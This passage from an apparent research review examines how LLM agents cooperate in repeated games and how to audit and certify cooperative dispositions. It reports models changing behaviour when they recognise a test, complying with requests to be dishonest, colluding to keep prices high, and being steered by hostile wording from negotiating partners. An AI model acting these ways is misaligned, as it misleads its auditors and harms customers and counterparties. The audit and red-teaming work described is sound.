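Affonso classifies Claude Opus 4.6 as a strict reciprocator, GPT-5 Nano as an unconditional defector, and the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders that may punish a single defection permanently. The cooperation rates don't establish that the Gemini 3 models hold lasting grudges. Both a grudge-holder and a tit-for-tat player always defect right after a defection, but the tit-for-tat player forgives as soon as the partner cooperates again. Telling them apart requires looking back more than one round. Affonso also applies his cut-offs inconsistently. He lists GPT-4.1 as a strict reciprocator, although it meets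 his definition of a grudge-holder by cooperating 72.2% of the time after cooperation and 1.5% after defection.

Llama 3.3 70B is the only model that cooperates more after a defection than after cooperation. Affonso argues that a partner could exploit this by defecting. With the traditional prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a constant defector would earn about 1.9 points per round against Llama and a constant cooperator about 0.4. Most of that gap arises because Llama rarely cooperates overall, rather than because its response is reversed. If it cooperated 14.3% of the time after both cooperation and defection, a defector would still earn about 1.6 points. Against Claude Opus 4.6, constant cooperation earns 2.8 points per round and constant defection 1.2, so even a selfish partner does better by cooperating.

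Llama's reversal may come from pooling the games rather than from a response to its opponents. If Llama cooperates more in the games where opponents defect more, the pooled rates will show this pattern even if Llama ignores its opponents within each game. Calculating the rates separately for each game would test this.

### Pairs of different models

Affonso tested 16 cheaper models against copies of themselves (self-play) and against one another (cross-play). Most cooperated at similar or lower rates in cross-play. Self-play may therefore overstate how much an agent will cooperate in a mixed population.

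Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a much sharper contrast. They paired each of four models with each of the others in both seats and ran each of the 12 pairings ten times for 50 rounds. When the models answered in one word and the actions were labelled Cooperate and Defect, the three larger models cooperated with one another in every round, as they do in self-play. When one of them played Llama-3-8B, both players defected almost throughout. The distances from equilibrium imply that each player cooperated in at most about 6% of rounds on average.

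Defecting in return was reasonable, but the result matters to anyone who has tested a model only against copies of itself, because replacing one of the two agents can lower the other's cooperation rate from 100% to almost zero. Step-by-step reasoning weakened both patterns and made the results vary more between runs.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that a single defecting agent makes cooperation collapse contagiously in mixed populations, but they tested only pairs. Contagion would mean that an agent that had met the defector then defected against a third agent. In a larger group, the larger models might instead defect only against Llama-3-8B and keep cooperating with each other. They could limit their retaliation this way only if their prompts recorded a separate history for each partner, not just the group's total.

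The mixed pairs also never played with neutral labels. In self-play with the neutral labels Circle and Square, Llama-3-8B cooperated more than the larger models, so it might also cooperate more than its partner in a mixed pair with these labels.

How much an agent benefits from coordination can also depend on which player it is. In the Battle of the Sexes, where the players prefer different outcomes but both want to match, 11 of the 12 pairings settled mostly or entirely on the first player's favourite, whichever model was the first player. That outcome was also the first option listed, so the models may have favoured either the player or the position in the list.

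Partners can also change during a game. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) entered language models in a tournament against 240 established strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When they replaced a cooperative opponent with a defecting one partway through, the models' cooperation fell by about 20% and then slowly recovered. When they switched to an opponent that mixed cooperation and defection, the models' cooperation fluctuated by about 5%, and the swings gradually shrank.

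The recovery is puzzling, because a player facing a constant defector gains nothing by returning to cooperation. The comparison with people is unreliable, partly because only ten people took part. The paper's introduction also describes the models as slower to adapt than humans, but its results give 3.7 rounds for the best model and 5.4 for people. The experiment provides some evidence that models react when a partner changes, but it is a poor measure of how quickly they do so.

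### Free-riding in groups

In a public goods game, a player who stops contributing to punish a free rider also hurts everyone else in the group. The others may respond by contributing less, so free-riding can spread among players who would otherwise have cooperated.

Suppose four of five players contribute 20 tokens in round 1 and the fifth never contributes. In each later round, the four contributors give the average of what the other players gave in the round before. Their contributions fall to 15 tokens each in round 2, 11.25 in round 3 and 1.5 in round 10. In a group of 50 with one free rider, contributors following the same rule still give about 17 tokens each in round 10, because one player has less effect on the average. But if contributors match the lowest contribution instead of the average, cooperation ends in round 2 at any group size.

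In the three-player games that Huynh and colleagues ran, 40 to 60% of agents contributed at the start, and contributions then fell. The agents also became more alike, with most settling on not contributing. Agents with selfish personas nearly all made the same choice soon after the first round, while among those with cooperative personas, some kept contributing and others defected until late in the game. Huynh and colleagues suggest that one agent's early free-riding discourages the others from contributing, especially in Vietnamese. This fits the pattern, but they did not test it, and each agent could have reduced its contributions simply because it knew the game would last ten rounds. To measure how much free-riding spreads, an experimenter could script one agent to free-ride in round 1 and compare the others' later contributions with those in a group where that agent contributed.

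A few free riders do not always end cooperation in a group. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports public goods games with mixed groups from six model families. It describes Qwen as a complete defector on its own, yet cooperation held at 99.5% over 20 rounds when one Qwen agent played with four Claude agents. In groups without a manager that contained both Qwen and Grok, the other defecting model, those two drifted towards contributing nothing by round 20.

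The paper concludes that a group of five can limit the effect of one defector but not of two. That threshold depends on which models are in the group. Two defectors may also reinforce each other, since each sees another player giving little. The agents saw only anonymous labels, so Qwen must have been responding to what the other players did rather than to their names.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three games, with populations of up to hundreds of agents. Welfare collapsed in all three models as the share of selfish agents grew, but how fast and how far it fell depended on the model and the game. Gemini was the most robust in the public goods game, and Claude in a game where the group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. In the third game, where agents drew on a common resource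 they could exhaust, Gemini's strategies worked in small groups but failed catastrophically in large ones. A test with four agents may therefore not predict how 64 will behave.

The study also let agents imitate others that had earned more, which drove large groups towards poor outcomes. A public goods game shows how this can happen. If three of four players each put 20 tokens into a pot that is multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally, everyone gets 24 tokens back, but the free rider has also kept its own 20 and ends up with 44. Agents that copy the highest earner therefore stop contributing, and if everyone does this, they all earn less than if all had contributed. A company that automatically kept its best-earning agents and replaced the rest could unintentionally produce this result.

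A group can cooperate stably whether its members reward cooperation or contribute regardless of what the others do. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) proposes distinguishing these cases by comparing an agent's choices with the best replies to partners whose behaviour is fixed. The difference matters because an agent that never responds to others can neither spread free-riding nor discourage it.

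*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found a similar gap between groups and individuals in a repeated dilemma on a network. Populations of models could match human groups in overall cooperation, but the models followed different rules from people after a partner cooperated or defected. Altered versions of related models also produced systematically different group behaviour, so even a modest change in training can affect how a whole population behaves.

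### Punishment, communication and partner choice

An elected manager had the clearest stabilising effect. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, each mixed group left out one of six model families, so four of the six mixes contained both defecting models, Grok and Qwen. With a manager, all six mixes reached 99 to 100% cooperation, and even groups made up only of Grok and Qwen reached 88%. Agents could count as cooperating without contributing all 20 tokens, and average contributions in the six mixes ranged from 14.85 to 19.85. It is unclear whether managers raised cooperation by enforcing contributions or only by giving the group a common expectation.

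The evidence on punishment is weaker. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, an agent could pay one token to take three from another agent, or pay one to give another agent one. In a group of seven, a free rider gains about 15.4 tokens by withholding all 20. If the other six each spent one token on punishing it, the free rider would lose 18 tokens, making free-riding unprofitable.

The models rarely punished each other. People in the original experiment by Gürerk and colleagues used 1.66 punishments for every reward, while Llama-3.3-70B used 0.06 and GPT-4o used none. Both models still kept contributions fairly high, so actual punishment can't have sustained them, although the threat of it may have helped. Each group contained copies of one model, which rarely free-rode, so these results don't show whether such agents would punish a persistent free rider from another developer.

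In the same game, agents could choose between a group with punishment and one without it, which is a limited form of partner choice. Llama-3.3-70B chose the group with punishment in 99.6% of cases and o1-mini in 28%, and o1-mini's contributions collapsed. This does not show that the group with punishment caused the higher contributions, since a model inclined to contribute may also prefer that group. Agents received new identifiers every round and could not avoid a particular free rider. An experiment that let agents remember and refuse individual partners would be a much better test of partner choice.

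Communication had no consistent effect in the two-player games already described. Written promises may do little to stop free-riding unless agents can enforce them, as they could with the contracts Tewolde and colleagues tested.

Forgiving agents might also stop retaliation from spreading. *SODE* (2026) describes an experiment that could test this with five copies of a model, some of them told to keep cooperating and resist retaliating. The experiment records the first round in which each agent defects against each of the others, which shows how defection spreads better than the group's average does.

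### When cooperation harms others

When agents in these games cooperate too little, they harm themselves and their group. In other settings, successful cooperation harms people outside the group.

Two competing sellers can face a prisoner's dilemma when they set their prices. Each earns 3 if both keep prices high and 1 if both keep them low, but if one undercuts the other, it earns 5 and its rival earns nothing. Keeping prices high counts as cooperation in this game, but for customers it is collusion, and they would be better off if both sellers defected.

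Reciprocity can support collusion as well as useful cooperation. If a seller responded to its rival's prices at Claude Opus 4.6's rates, the rival would earn about 2.8 points per round by keeping prices high and 1.2 by cutting them. A seller that always undercut, like the defecting member of a mixed pair, would break the collusion and help customers. Managers, contracts and punishment could also help sustain a cartel.

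Affonso cites experiments by Calvano and colleagues (2020) in which pricing algorithms learned to collude without being instructed to. Those algorithms were not language models and learned by trial and error over many rounds. The experiments show that collusion needs no explicit agreement, but they did not measure how often language models would collude. A model that cooperates when an option is called "Cooperate" might refuse to fix prices because it identifies the practice as illegal, or might fail to identify it when the prompt mentions only profits.

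A cooperation rate cannot show whether agents cooperate out of concern for others or only respond to each other's moves, because it measures only how the players treat each other. A direct test would have the same two agents play two versions of a game. Their own payoffs would be the same in both, but in one version a third party would lose something whenever they cooperated. Agents that cooperate out of concern for others should cooperate less in that version, while agents that respond only to each other's moves should play both versions the same way.

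## How a cooperative disposition can be audited

A cooperation rate from one prompt is a poor guide to how an agent will behave when the prompt, the partner or the task changes. To audit a cooperative disposition, the auditor makes a claim about the agent, changes the set-up in ways that should leave the claim true, and reports where it holds and where it fails.

Ye and colleagues set out a five-step audit procedure in their Social Simulation Audit Card. They wrote it for simulations in which language models stand in for people, but it also works for a company's AI agent.

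1. State the claim precisely enough that it could turn out to be false. "The agent is cooperative" is too vague. "In ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, the agent cooperates at least 80% of the time after its partner has cooperated" is testable.
2. List the changes under which the claim should hold, and decide for each one whether a sensible player could have a reason to respond to it.
3. Choose the threshold, the alternative prompts, the models and the number of runs before looking at any results.
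4. Run the tests and report the size of every effect with its margin of error.
5. Limit the conclusion to the tested conditions, and name the changes left untested.

The third step is easy to skip, but an auditor who skips it may see a drop of nine points and then decide that ten is acceptable. Without any threshold, the audit may give no answer. In one simulation, Ye and colleagues examine the claim that 100 agents discussing AI regulation on a social network form an echo chamber. In their position paper, they count the network as an echo chamber if more than 50% of interactions are between like-minded agents. The share is 46% when the network links few like-minded agents and 54% when it links more of them, so the claim holds only in some networks. In the later study, they set no such criterion and reach no verdict on the claim.

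### Which changes should matter

Ye and colleagues classify possible changes using TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations). A design change alters part of the system itself, such as the model behind the agents, their goals, who meets whom, or the population size. A representation change describes the same system differently, for example by changing the text layout, the order of the instructions, the wording, the format of past events, or the sequence in which interactions appear.

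We can't tell from this distinction whether a change should affect behaviour, so Ye and colleagues separately ask whether the change has a meaningful counterpart in human behaviour or social theory. The table gives an example of each combination. The design changes come from the echo-chamber simulation.

| | Should not affect the conclusion | May reasonably affect it |
|---|---|---|
| **Representation** | Layout of a persona | Moral wording of a game |
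| **Design** | Number of past rounds an agent remembers | How often linked agents share an opinion |

Some of these decisions are debatable. Ye and colleagues use the left column for the probability that an agent is active, although real people also differ in how often they post. Auditors using the card are asked to explain each decision and record their doubts, so readers can at least disagree with a specific judgement.

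An audit ends in one of four verdicts. A claim is robust if it meets its threshold under every change tested and the tests are broad and precise enough to give confidence in that result. It is scope-limited if it holds only in some of the relevant conditions, and implementation-sensitive if an irrelevant change substantially alters the conclusion. If the tests cover too little or are too imprecise, the verdict is inconclusive.

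Ye and colleagues applied the card to the claim that two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperate stably over ten rounds. The 75-point gap between persona layouts makes this claim implementation-sensitive. Moral wording raised cooperation by 19 points, but they consider framing relevant, so this result only means the claim should specify the framing. They had set no tolerance, so they could not decide whether the 6-point effect of memory format mattered. On the estimate alone, the effect would exceed a tolerance of five points but fall within one of ten. They acknowledge in their position paper that its case studies were not preregistered audits.

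### Objections to auditing

In the position paper, Ye and colleagues also answer several objections, including that every empirical method is sensitive to its set-up. They agree, but reply that other fields have developed protocols for this. Social scientists, for example, sometimes rerun an analysis under many reasonable choices to see whether the result holds.

Critics may also object that language models are not people, so even a robust simulation can only suggest hypotheses about human behaviour. Ye and colleagues respond that stronger claims need stronger audits. An exploratory simulation needs modest checks, a causal claim needs more, and a policy recommendation needs the most. The objection doesn't apply to an audit of a deployed agent, because the auditor is studying the agent's own behaviour.

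The cost of an audit is a harder problem. Ye and colleagues recommend testing the changes most likely to undermine the claim, trying several versions of each, and covering several model families before generalising. They also recommend that researchers report what they did not test, so that others can fill the gaps.

Auditors need to choose which changes to test, but the position paper argues that nobody can tell which ones matter without an audit. For claims about stable cooperation, it prioritizes persona layout and game framing over memory format. This ranking suits GPT-5.2 but perhaps not Gemini 2.5 Flash, where memory format had a larger estimated effect than framing, although neither effect was statistically significant. A cheap first round of tests can find the largest effects but will miss moderate ones.

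### From simulations to deployed agents

The scheme needs several changes before it suits an agent that negotiates or buys for a company. In a simulation, the model is one more assumption to vary, because a finding about society should not depend on which model was used. But a company relies on one model version, so it needs to audit only that version and repeat the audit when it moves to a new release.

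Which details should affect a model's behaviour also depends on what the model is used for. A simulation of people should probably respond to the name of a game, since people do. But a purchasing agent should not concede more because a contract has a friendly title. An auditor should judge a deployed agent by what the company wants it to respond to, rather than by how people behave.

Researchers write every prompt in a simulation, but a deployed agent also reads text from customers, suppliers and other agents. Some of these parties would profit from finding wording that makes it concede. The auditor should therefore have people try to produce the worst result that an outsider could. The tests should cover the complete product, including its standing instructions, memory and tools.

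The verdicts can then guide how the company uses the agent. The company should use a scope-limited agent only in the conditions where it passed. If the claim is implementation-sensitive, the company should freeze the exact prompt and repeat the tests after any edit. The auditor also has to consider people outside the game, because agents that reliably cooperate to keep prices high would pass every stability test.

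### Measures beyond the average

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of its decisions when its persona was written in prose, 97% when it was in a table and 23% when it was in bullet points. The average, 73%, is not close to any of these rates. An audit should report the average, the lowest rate and the prompt that produced the lowest rate.

Averages over models can be even more misleading. In Cobben and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma stories, 15 models cooperated 47% of the time on average, almost exactly the human average in Sally's meta-analysis. But only two of the 15 were within ten percentage points of that figure. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98% of the stories and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%.

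Invariance tests, such as rescaling the payoffs, let an auditor look for faults without first deciding how cooperative the agent should be. Neutral paraphrases provide a baseline for judging the effects of other changes, such as moral wording. But a model that always defects passes every invariance test, so the audit also needs a minimum cooperation rate.

An audit that uses only one kind of partner can miss or underestimate the effect of a persona's format. When Ye and colleagues paired copies of GPT-5.2, the prose and table versions of the persona differed by only about one point, but against four scripted partners they differed by 59 points on average. The gap between the prose and bullet-point versions was instead much larger when copies played each other than when they played scripted partners. Tewolde and colleagues make the related point that performance in games like these can only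 be measured relative to a particular population of agents.

Conditional rates can show how an agent responds to its partner, but they are easy to misread. Suppose two agents ignore each other, and each repeats its own last move 95% of the time. They share a prompt, so they make the same move in 90% of rounds. Each cooperates half the time. Each agent then cooperates in 86% of rounds after its partner cooperates and 14% after its partner defects. This looks like strong reciprocity, although neither agent is reacting to the other.

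Han and colleagues avoid this mistake by separating the rates by both players' last moves. They call the effect of a player's own last move "persistence" and the effect of the partner's last move "reciprocity". Persistence was larger than reciprocity in all five main models, though only modestly in Claude Haiku 4.5. They also compared each player's moves with four textbook strategies, including tit-for-tat. About 95% of the players labelled as tit-for-tat did not match any of the four exactly, so an auditor should trust the conditional rates more than a strategy label.

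An audit should report last-round play separately, because it can change sharply between releases while the average barely moves. Scores for variability need more care, because some variation is appropriate. An agent should respond to a real change in incentives, and it can't respond to its partner if it never changes its move between rounds. But in FAIRGAME, Buscemi and colleagues score variation between repeated games, languages, harsh and mild payoffs, and rounds, and treat more of it as worse in all four cases.

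The auditor also has to check that the agent understands the game, because a model can be stable by misunderstanding the rules in the same way every time. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) tested models on the centipede game, in which players take turns either to end the game and take 75% of a resource or to pass. The models' default behaviour was stable across versions of the game and the prompt. Most models passed more than 97% of the comprehension tests, but GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen 3.5 9B passed fewer than 23%. The two GPT models nearly always failed on the same question.

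Unreadable answers can also distort the results. Han and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both record a defection when repeated attempts to read a model's answer fail. Han and colleagues limited such cases to 2% of decisions. Without such a limit, a new prompt format that only produced more unreadable answers would appear to make the agent less cooperative.

### How many games an audit needs

Suppose an agent cooperates 50% of the time with one prompt, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 60% with another. Two numbers describe how reliable the test should be. The usual choices are a 5% risk of a false alarm when the prompts have the same effect, and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of this size, called the power of the test. The number of independent games needed for each prompt is approximately

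(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk and the 80% power. The auditor needs about 400 games per prompt to detect a ten-point shift and about 1,560 to detect a five-point shift.

The calculation assumes one decision per game. Ten rounds of the same game provide more information than one round, but less than ten separate games, because each move depends on earlier ones. If ρ is the correlation between any two rounds of the same game, the required number of ten-round games is 385 × (1 + 9ρ)/10.

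| Correlation between rounds | Ten-round games per prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 39 |
| 0.1 | 73 |
| 0.5 | 212 |
| 1 | 385 |

The bottom row of the table describes a player that makes the same move throughout. An auditor who doesn't know the correlation should plan for 400 games. Measuring last-round cooperation takes about that many anyway, because each game has only one last round. The two players also influence each other, so the analysis should treat the whole game as one observation, as Han and colleagues do in their main tests.

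Ye and colleagues ran 30 games per condition, which was plenty to detect a 75-point gap. But if each game counts as one observation, 30 games give 80% power only to detect shifts of about 32 points or more from a baseline of 50%.

A small sample also makes it too easy to declare a claim robust, because too few games may be the only reason no significant difference was found. In their position paper, Ye and colleagues found that showing agents more posts significantly strengthened the echo chamber, while making them active more often had no significant effect. In the later study, both results were the other way round for the same model, again with 30 runs per condition. The two papers used different statistical tests, but the estimated effects also differed.

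An auditor can count two prompts as having nearly the same effect if the entire 90% confidence interval for the difference in cooperation rates lies between −10 and +10 percentage points. If the true cooperation rate is 50% with both prompts, the auditor needs about 430 independent games per prompt for an 80% chance of meeting this standard. If the true rates differ by five points, the auditor needs more than 1,200 games per prompt for the same chance.

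Han and colleagues' ten payoff scales, five languages and four persona pairings make 200 combinations for each model. Running 400 games of each combination would take 80,000 games. Running 20 of each would take 4,000 and still give every scale 400 games, because each game counts towards its scale, its language and its persona pairing. But each scale in each language would get only 80 games, too few to detect a moderate effect specific to that combination.

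Running more tests produces more false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% even if none of the changes has an effect. Ye and colleagues use Holm's correction, which sets the strictest threshold for the smallest p-value. With 20 tests, that threshold is 0.0025, and detecting a ten-percentage-point shift at that level takes about 730 games per prompt.

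Sampling noise similarly makes the worst-case rate look too low. If an agent's true cooperation rate is 50% with each of 20 prompts, and the auditor plays 100 independent single-round games with each, the lowest observed rate will be about 41% on average. The auditor should rerun the worst prompt with new games and report the new rate.

### Recognising the game and recognising the test

A model may recognise the prisoner's dilemma and repeat a learned answer, even when the story is changed. Buscemi and colleagues turned the game into a story about plane crash survivors deciding whether to hunt together, and described consequences such as starvation instead of giving numbers. Cooperation stayed high, and when asked, the models identified the story as a prisoner's dilemma. The question may have prompted them to look for a familiar game, so their answer does not prove that they recognised it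 while playing.

A better check changes the payoffs so that defection, the familiar answer to the prisoner's dilemma, is wrong. An auditor could keep the game's usual wording but give both players 2 points whenever their choices differ. Cooperating then earns more than defecting, with 3 points rather than 2 against a cooperator and 2 rather than 1 against a defector. A model that still defects is probably not basing its choice on the payoffs.

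A separate problem is that a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested than it would in real use, which would undermine the whole audit. Cobben and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge to search the written reasoning of ten models for cases where a model recognised that it was being tested and changed its behaviour to pass. The judge found such cases in 0.34% of the samples on average, and in no more than 2% for any model.

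These low figures show that models rarely wrote that they were being tested, but a model may recognise a test without saying so. The figures also come from detailed stories about risks such as arms races, and a bare table of payoffs may look much more like a test. An auditor can check whether a model cooperates differently when it believes it is being tested by adding a sentence that describes the game as a test in some runs and as live use in others. If cooperation changes, results from an obvious test are a poor guide to real use. If it doesn't, the model may have ignored the sentence, so the check can't rule out a problem.

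### From games to realistic tasks

Seven models appear in both Affonso's cooperation games, which use neutral letters and points, and Cobben and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma stories. The table compares how often they cooperated in each.

| Model | Affonso's games | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 9% |
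| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 84% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 49% |

Cooperation rates in the games and in the stories are practically uncorrelated (r = −0.03). Someone who used the games to choose between Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B would have picked the model that cooperated less in the stories.

The comparison is rough because Affonso's rates cover several games, mostly repeated, while each story calls for a single decision. This difference may explain the Gemini results. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the last round of Affonso's games, which resembles a single decision because no rounds follow it. But GPT-5 Nano also almost never cooperated in the last round, and it cooperated in half of the stories, so the number of rounds is not the whole explanation.

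The stories are still very different from real work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that game studies typically give a scripted prompt to a plain model, without the tools or other additions that would make it an agent. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) raises the broader question of what a model's behaviour in an economic game is evidence of.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* uses a task closer to office work, in which ten agents need information from one another over 20 rounds. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while the less capable o3-mini achieved 50%. The study also separated willingness from skill. GPT-5 Mini was among the models that knew when to submit finished work, but it answered only 45% of requests for information. An audit of a working agent could make the same distinction, since training an agent to use its tools better will not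 help if it is withholding information.

Across the eight models in that study, general capability correlated at only 0.16 with task performance. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship is still possible. To test whether game scores predict cooperation at work, each agent would have to play the games and then do a realistic task with similar incentives. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80% power would take about 29 agents.

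## Whether such dispositions can be relied on or certified

An audit describes how an agent behaved in a set of tests. A certificate also encourages people who never saw the tests to rely on the result. A supplier who hears that a buyer's agent is certified as cooperative will expect it to cooperate next month in a negotiation that nobody has tested.

That expectation is reasonable only if the certificate names a defined property, the auditor tests for it under conditions like those of use, and the agent keeps that property between testing and use. The table shows which of these requirements each source of instability mainly threatens.

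| Source of change | Condition at risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Type of game or story | Defined property | A model can cooperate in one game and defect in another |
| Partner's behaviour | Defined property | One agent can have a high rate with one partner and a low rate with the next |
| Action labels, layout, payoff units, language | Test resembles use | Real negotiations contain words and sums that the auditor never tried |
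| Persona, reasoning setting | Test resembles use | The company that runs the agent can change both after the test |
| New release, change in how the developer runs the model | Persistence | The customer may not notice the change |

The first condition is the easiest to meet. A definition such as "cooperates at least 80% of the time after its partner has cooperated" depends much less on the partner than an overall cooperation rate does. The definition also has to specify who should benefit, since two sellers with this property could keep prices high together.

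The second condition covers both the prompt and how the model chooses each word. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that, on one of their random dilemmas, Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in 98% of decisions when it always took its most likely word, and in 1% when it drew its words at random in the usual way. The 98% comes from a single run, but a certificate would have to specify this setting too.

A model's cooperative disposition can change even if its version and prompt stay the same, because anyone who runs an open model can alter its internal states. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos warn that using the direction they found in Llama-3-8B to suppress an agent's cooperation would make it more exploitative in negotiations and auctions.

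### Is behaviour this changeable any basis for safety?

One position is that such dispositions cannot be relied on or certified, because a safety claim has to hold in the worst case an outsider can produce. In a negotiation, the other side writes part of the agent's prompt. If renaming the options can halve the agent's cooperation rate, a hostile partner only has to find names that have this effect.

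Some researchers come close to this view, but their claims are narrower. Ye and colleagues hold that nobody should draw a scientific claim from simulations unless an audit can support it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that one kind of measure, how often players choose equilibrium actions, is not safety evidence by itself. Neither claim rules out giving some weight to a well-tested disposition.

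An agent's own company may also tell it to cheat. Affonso cites experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which language models complied with requests to be dishonest 79 to 98% of the time, compared with 42% for people. A supplier who relies on the disposition of a buyer's agent may therefore lose that protection as soon as the buyer gives such an instruction.

Models may differ too much for such a sweeping conclusion. The persona layouts that greatly changed how GPT-5.2 played had much less effect on DeepSeek V3.2. Many uses can also tolerate some failures. If an agent handles 1,000 small orders and has an independent 10% chance of failing on each, it will almost always fail on between 80 and 120 of them, and the company can budget for that.

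But failures caused by wording are correlated. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that a revised template makes the agent fail on every order. The expected number of failures is still 100, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000. An average cooperation rate doesn't show which of the two cases applies. The reply therefore works for an agent whose failures are scattered, but much less well for one that a single edit can cause to fail on every order.

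### Would a payoff-following agent be easier to forecast?

If norms are so fragile, an agent that consistently pursued the stated payoffs might be safer, because a partner could read the contract, work out what the agent gains from each choice, and predict what it will do. But the evidence that agents pursue payoffs consistently is poor.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested four models on 48 random games with neutral labels. Depending on the model, play came close to an equilibrium in 0 to 42% of the games. When the models always chose the most likely word, the range was 4 to 54%, and Llama-3-8B's share rose from 8% to 46%. Someone who predicted equilibrium play from the payoffs would have been wrong about most games for most models.

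Even a model that plays each option at the equilibrium frequency can be predictable. In matching pennies, two players each pick a side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, both players pick at random, with equal chances for each side. The larger models got the frequencies right by switching sides at a high rate, which an observant opponent could exploit. In some runs, one player won every round although the measured distance from equilibrium was zero.

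Llama-3-8B did worse in the 12 random games whose only equilibrium requires randomising. When the model always chose its most likely word, two copies playing each other repeated the same pair of moves from the second round onwards in five of those games. One copy lost every round from then on, by up to 391 points in total. That copy's next move was very easy to predict from its previous move, but not from its payoffs.

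An agent that follows a norm of strict reciprocity can be almost as easy to predict as one that always defects, provided that the forecaster can see what the partner did. Suppose a forecaster knows only the partner's last move and always guesses the agent's more common response to it. Using Affonso's conditional rates, the forecaster would be right about Claude Opus 4.6, a strict reciprocator, 93% of the time after the partner cooperated and 96% after it defected. For GPT-5 Nano, which nearly always defects, the figures are 98% and 99%. For DeepSeek-R1, they are 51% and 77%.

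All these forecasts use one family of prompts. GPT-5 Nano was the easiest model to forecast in Affonso's games, but in the stories that Cobben and colleagues wrote, it cooperated about half the time, which made it as hard to predict as a coin toss. Neither norms nor payoffs seem to make a model predictable across settings. It helps to have seen the model play in a very similar setting.

### Sensitivity to context as part of a norm

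A second position is that behaviour can change with context without being faulty. Under ordinary social norms, people should treat a friend, a rival and a known cheat differently, and someone who behaved identically towards all three would be following a habit rather than a norm. People also cooperate more in a game called the "Community Game" than in one with the same payoffs called the "Wall Street Game". If certification required the same cooperation rate in every context, most decent people would fail and an agent that always defects would pass.

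Ye and colleagues accept part of this argument, since they do not treat a response to a real social difference as by itself a sign of fragility.

The defence doesn't apply to payoff units and formatting, because neither carries social meaning. No norm of cooperation explains why Grok 4.20's cooperation rate varied by 64 percentage points as Han and colleagues rescaled the payoffs of the same game.

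The direction in which a persona changes a model's behaviour also matters. An agent that follows norms should cooperate more when its instructions describe it as cooperative, but Qwen3 235B-A22B cooperated far less. It may have misread the game, in which case its sensitivity to the persona reflected confusion about the task rather than social judgement.

These replies suggest a better property to certify than a constant cooperation rate. An auditor could certify that the agent cooperates at least 20 percentage points more with a partner that has kept its promises than with one that has broken them, and that its cooperation rate changes by less than 5 points when only the layout or the units change. An agent that always defects would fail the first condition, and GPT-5.2 would fail the second. The auditor would still have to defend the choice of 20 points, because people disagree about how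 much a broken promise should count.

### One version, one template, one set of partners

A more modest proposal is a certificate that covers only one model version, one prompt template and a named set of partners. Ye and colleagues come closest to this position. They argue that researchers should measure robustness for each claim and each model instead of assuming it, and they limit every verdict to the conditions tested. However, they are writing about simulations of society and do not propose a certificate for commercial agents.

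The best evidence for relying on a model's cooperative disposition is that some models' behavior changed little. In Affonso's study, four frontier models from Anthropic each cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time. Changing the persona layout hardly affected DeepSeek V3.2, and Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate varied by only 8 percentage points across ten payoff scales. A company that writes its own prompts, fixes the model version and deals with the same few suppliers can also hold constant many things that a researcher would vary.

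But a model that is steady under one change may not be steady under another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the steadiest of the five main models when Han and colleagues rescaled the payoffs, but the least steady of the four when Ye and colleagues changed the persona's layout, with a gap of about 77 points. The similarity among Anthropic's frontier models is also based on averages over one family of prompts, and two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, differ by 27 points in the last round. An auditor therefore has to test every change that the certificate doesn't rule out, since good results on one are weak evidence about the others.

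Running more games on the same prompt doesn't show how a model will behave when the wording changes. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiments, the three larger models cooperated in every round of all ten runs with the usual labels, but cooperated less when the options had neutral names.

Even a single template can produce thousands of different prompts, because it has gaps for the product, the sum, the currency and the delivery date. A larger sum may change the scale of the payoffs, and some models fail when that scale changes. The auditor should therefore fill the gaps with values from real orders, including the extremes. The company can then use ordinary software to compare each new prompt with the tested range and send anything outside it to a person. A narrow certificate with such a check is worth having, but the check provides much of the protection.

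### Relying on rules around the agents

The remaining position goes further and gives dispositions little or no weight. Businesses rarely depend on their suppliers' good nature. They use contracts, deposits, inspections and courts, and could do the same with agents.

A sanction works by changing the payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a monitor might catch a fraction q of all defections and fine each one it catches F points. Against a cooperator, defecting would then earn 5 − qF on average and cooperating would earn 3. Against a defector, defecting would earn 1 − qF on average and cooperating would earn 0. Cooperation is the better choice in both cases if qF is greater than 2. The fine must therefore be more than 2 points if the monitor catches every defection, and more than 8 if it catches a quarter of them.

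Experiments give this position some support. Contracts greatly increased cooperation among the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested. Affonso cites work by Crandall and colleagues in which machine agents sustained cooperation with people once they had explicit ways to signal.
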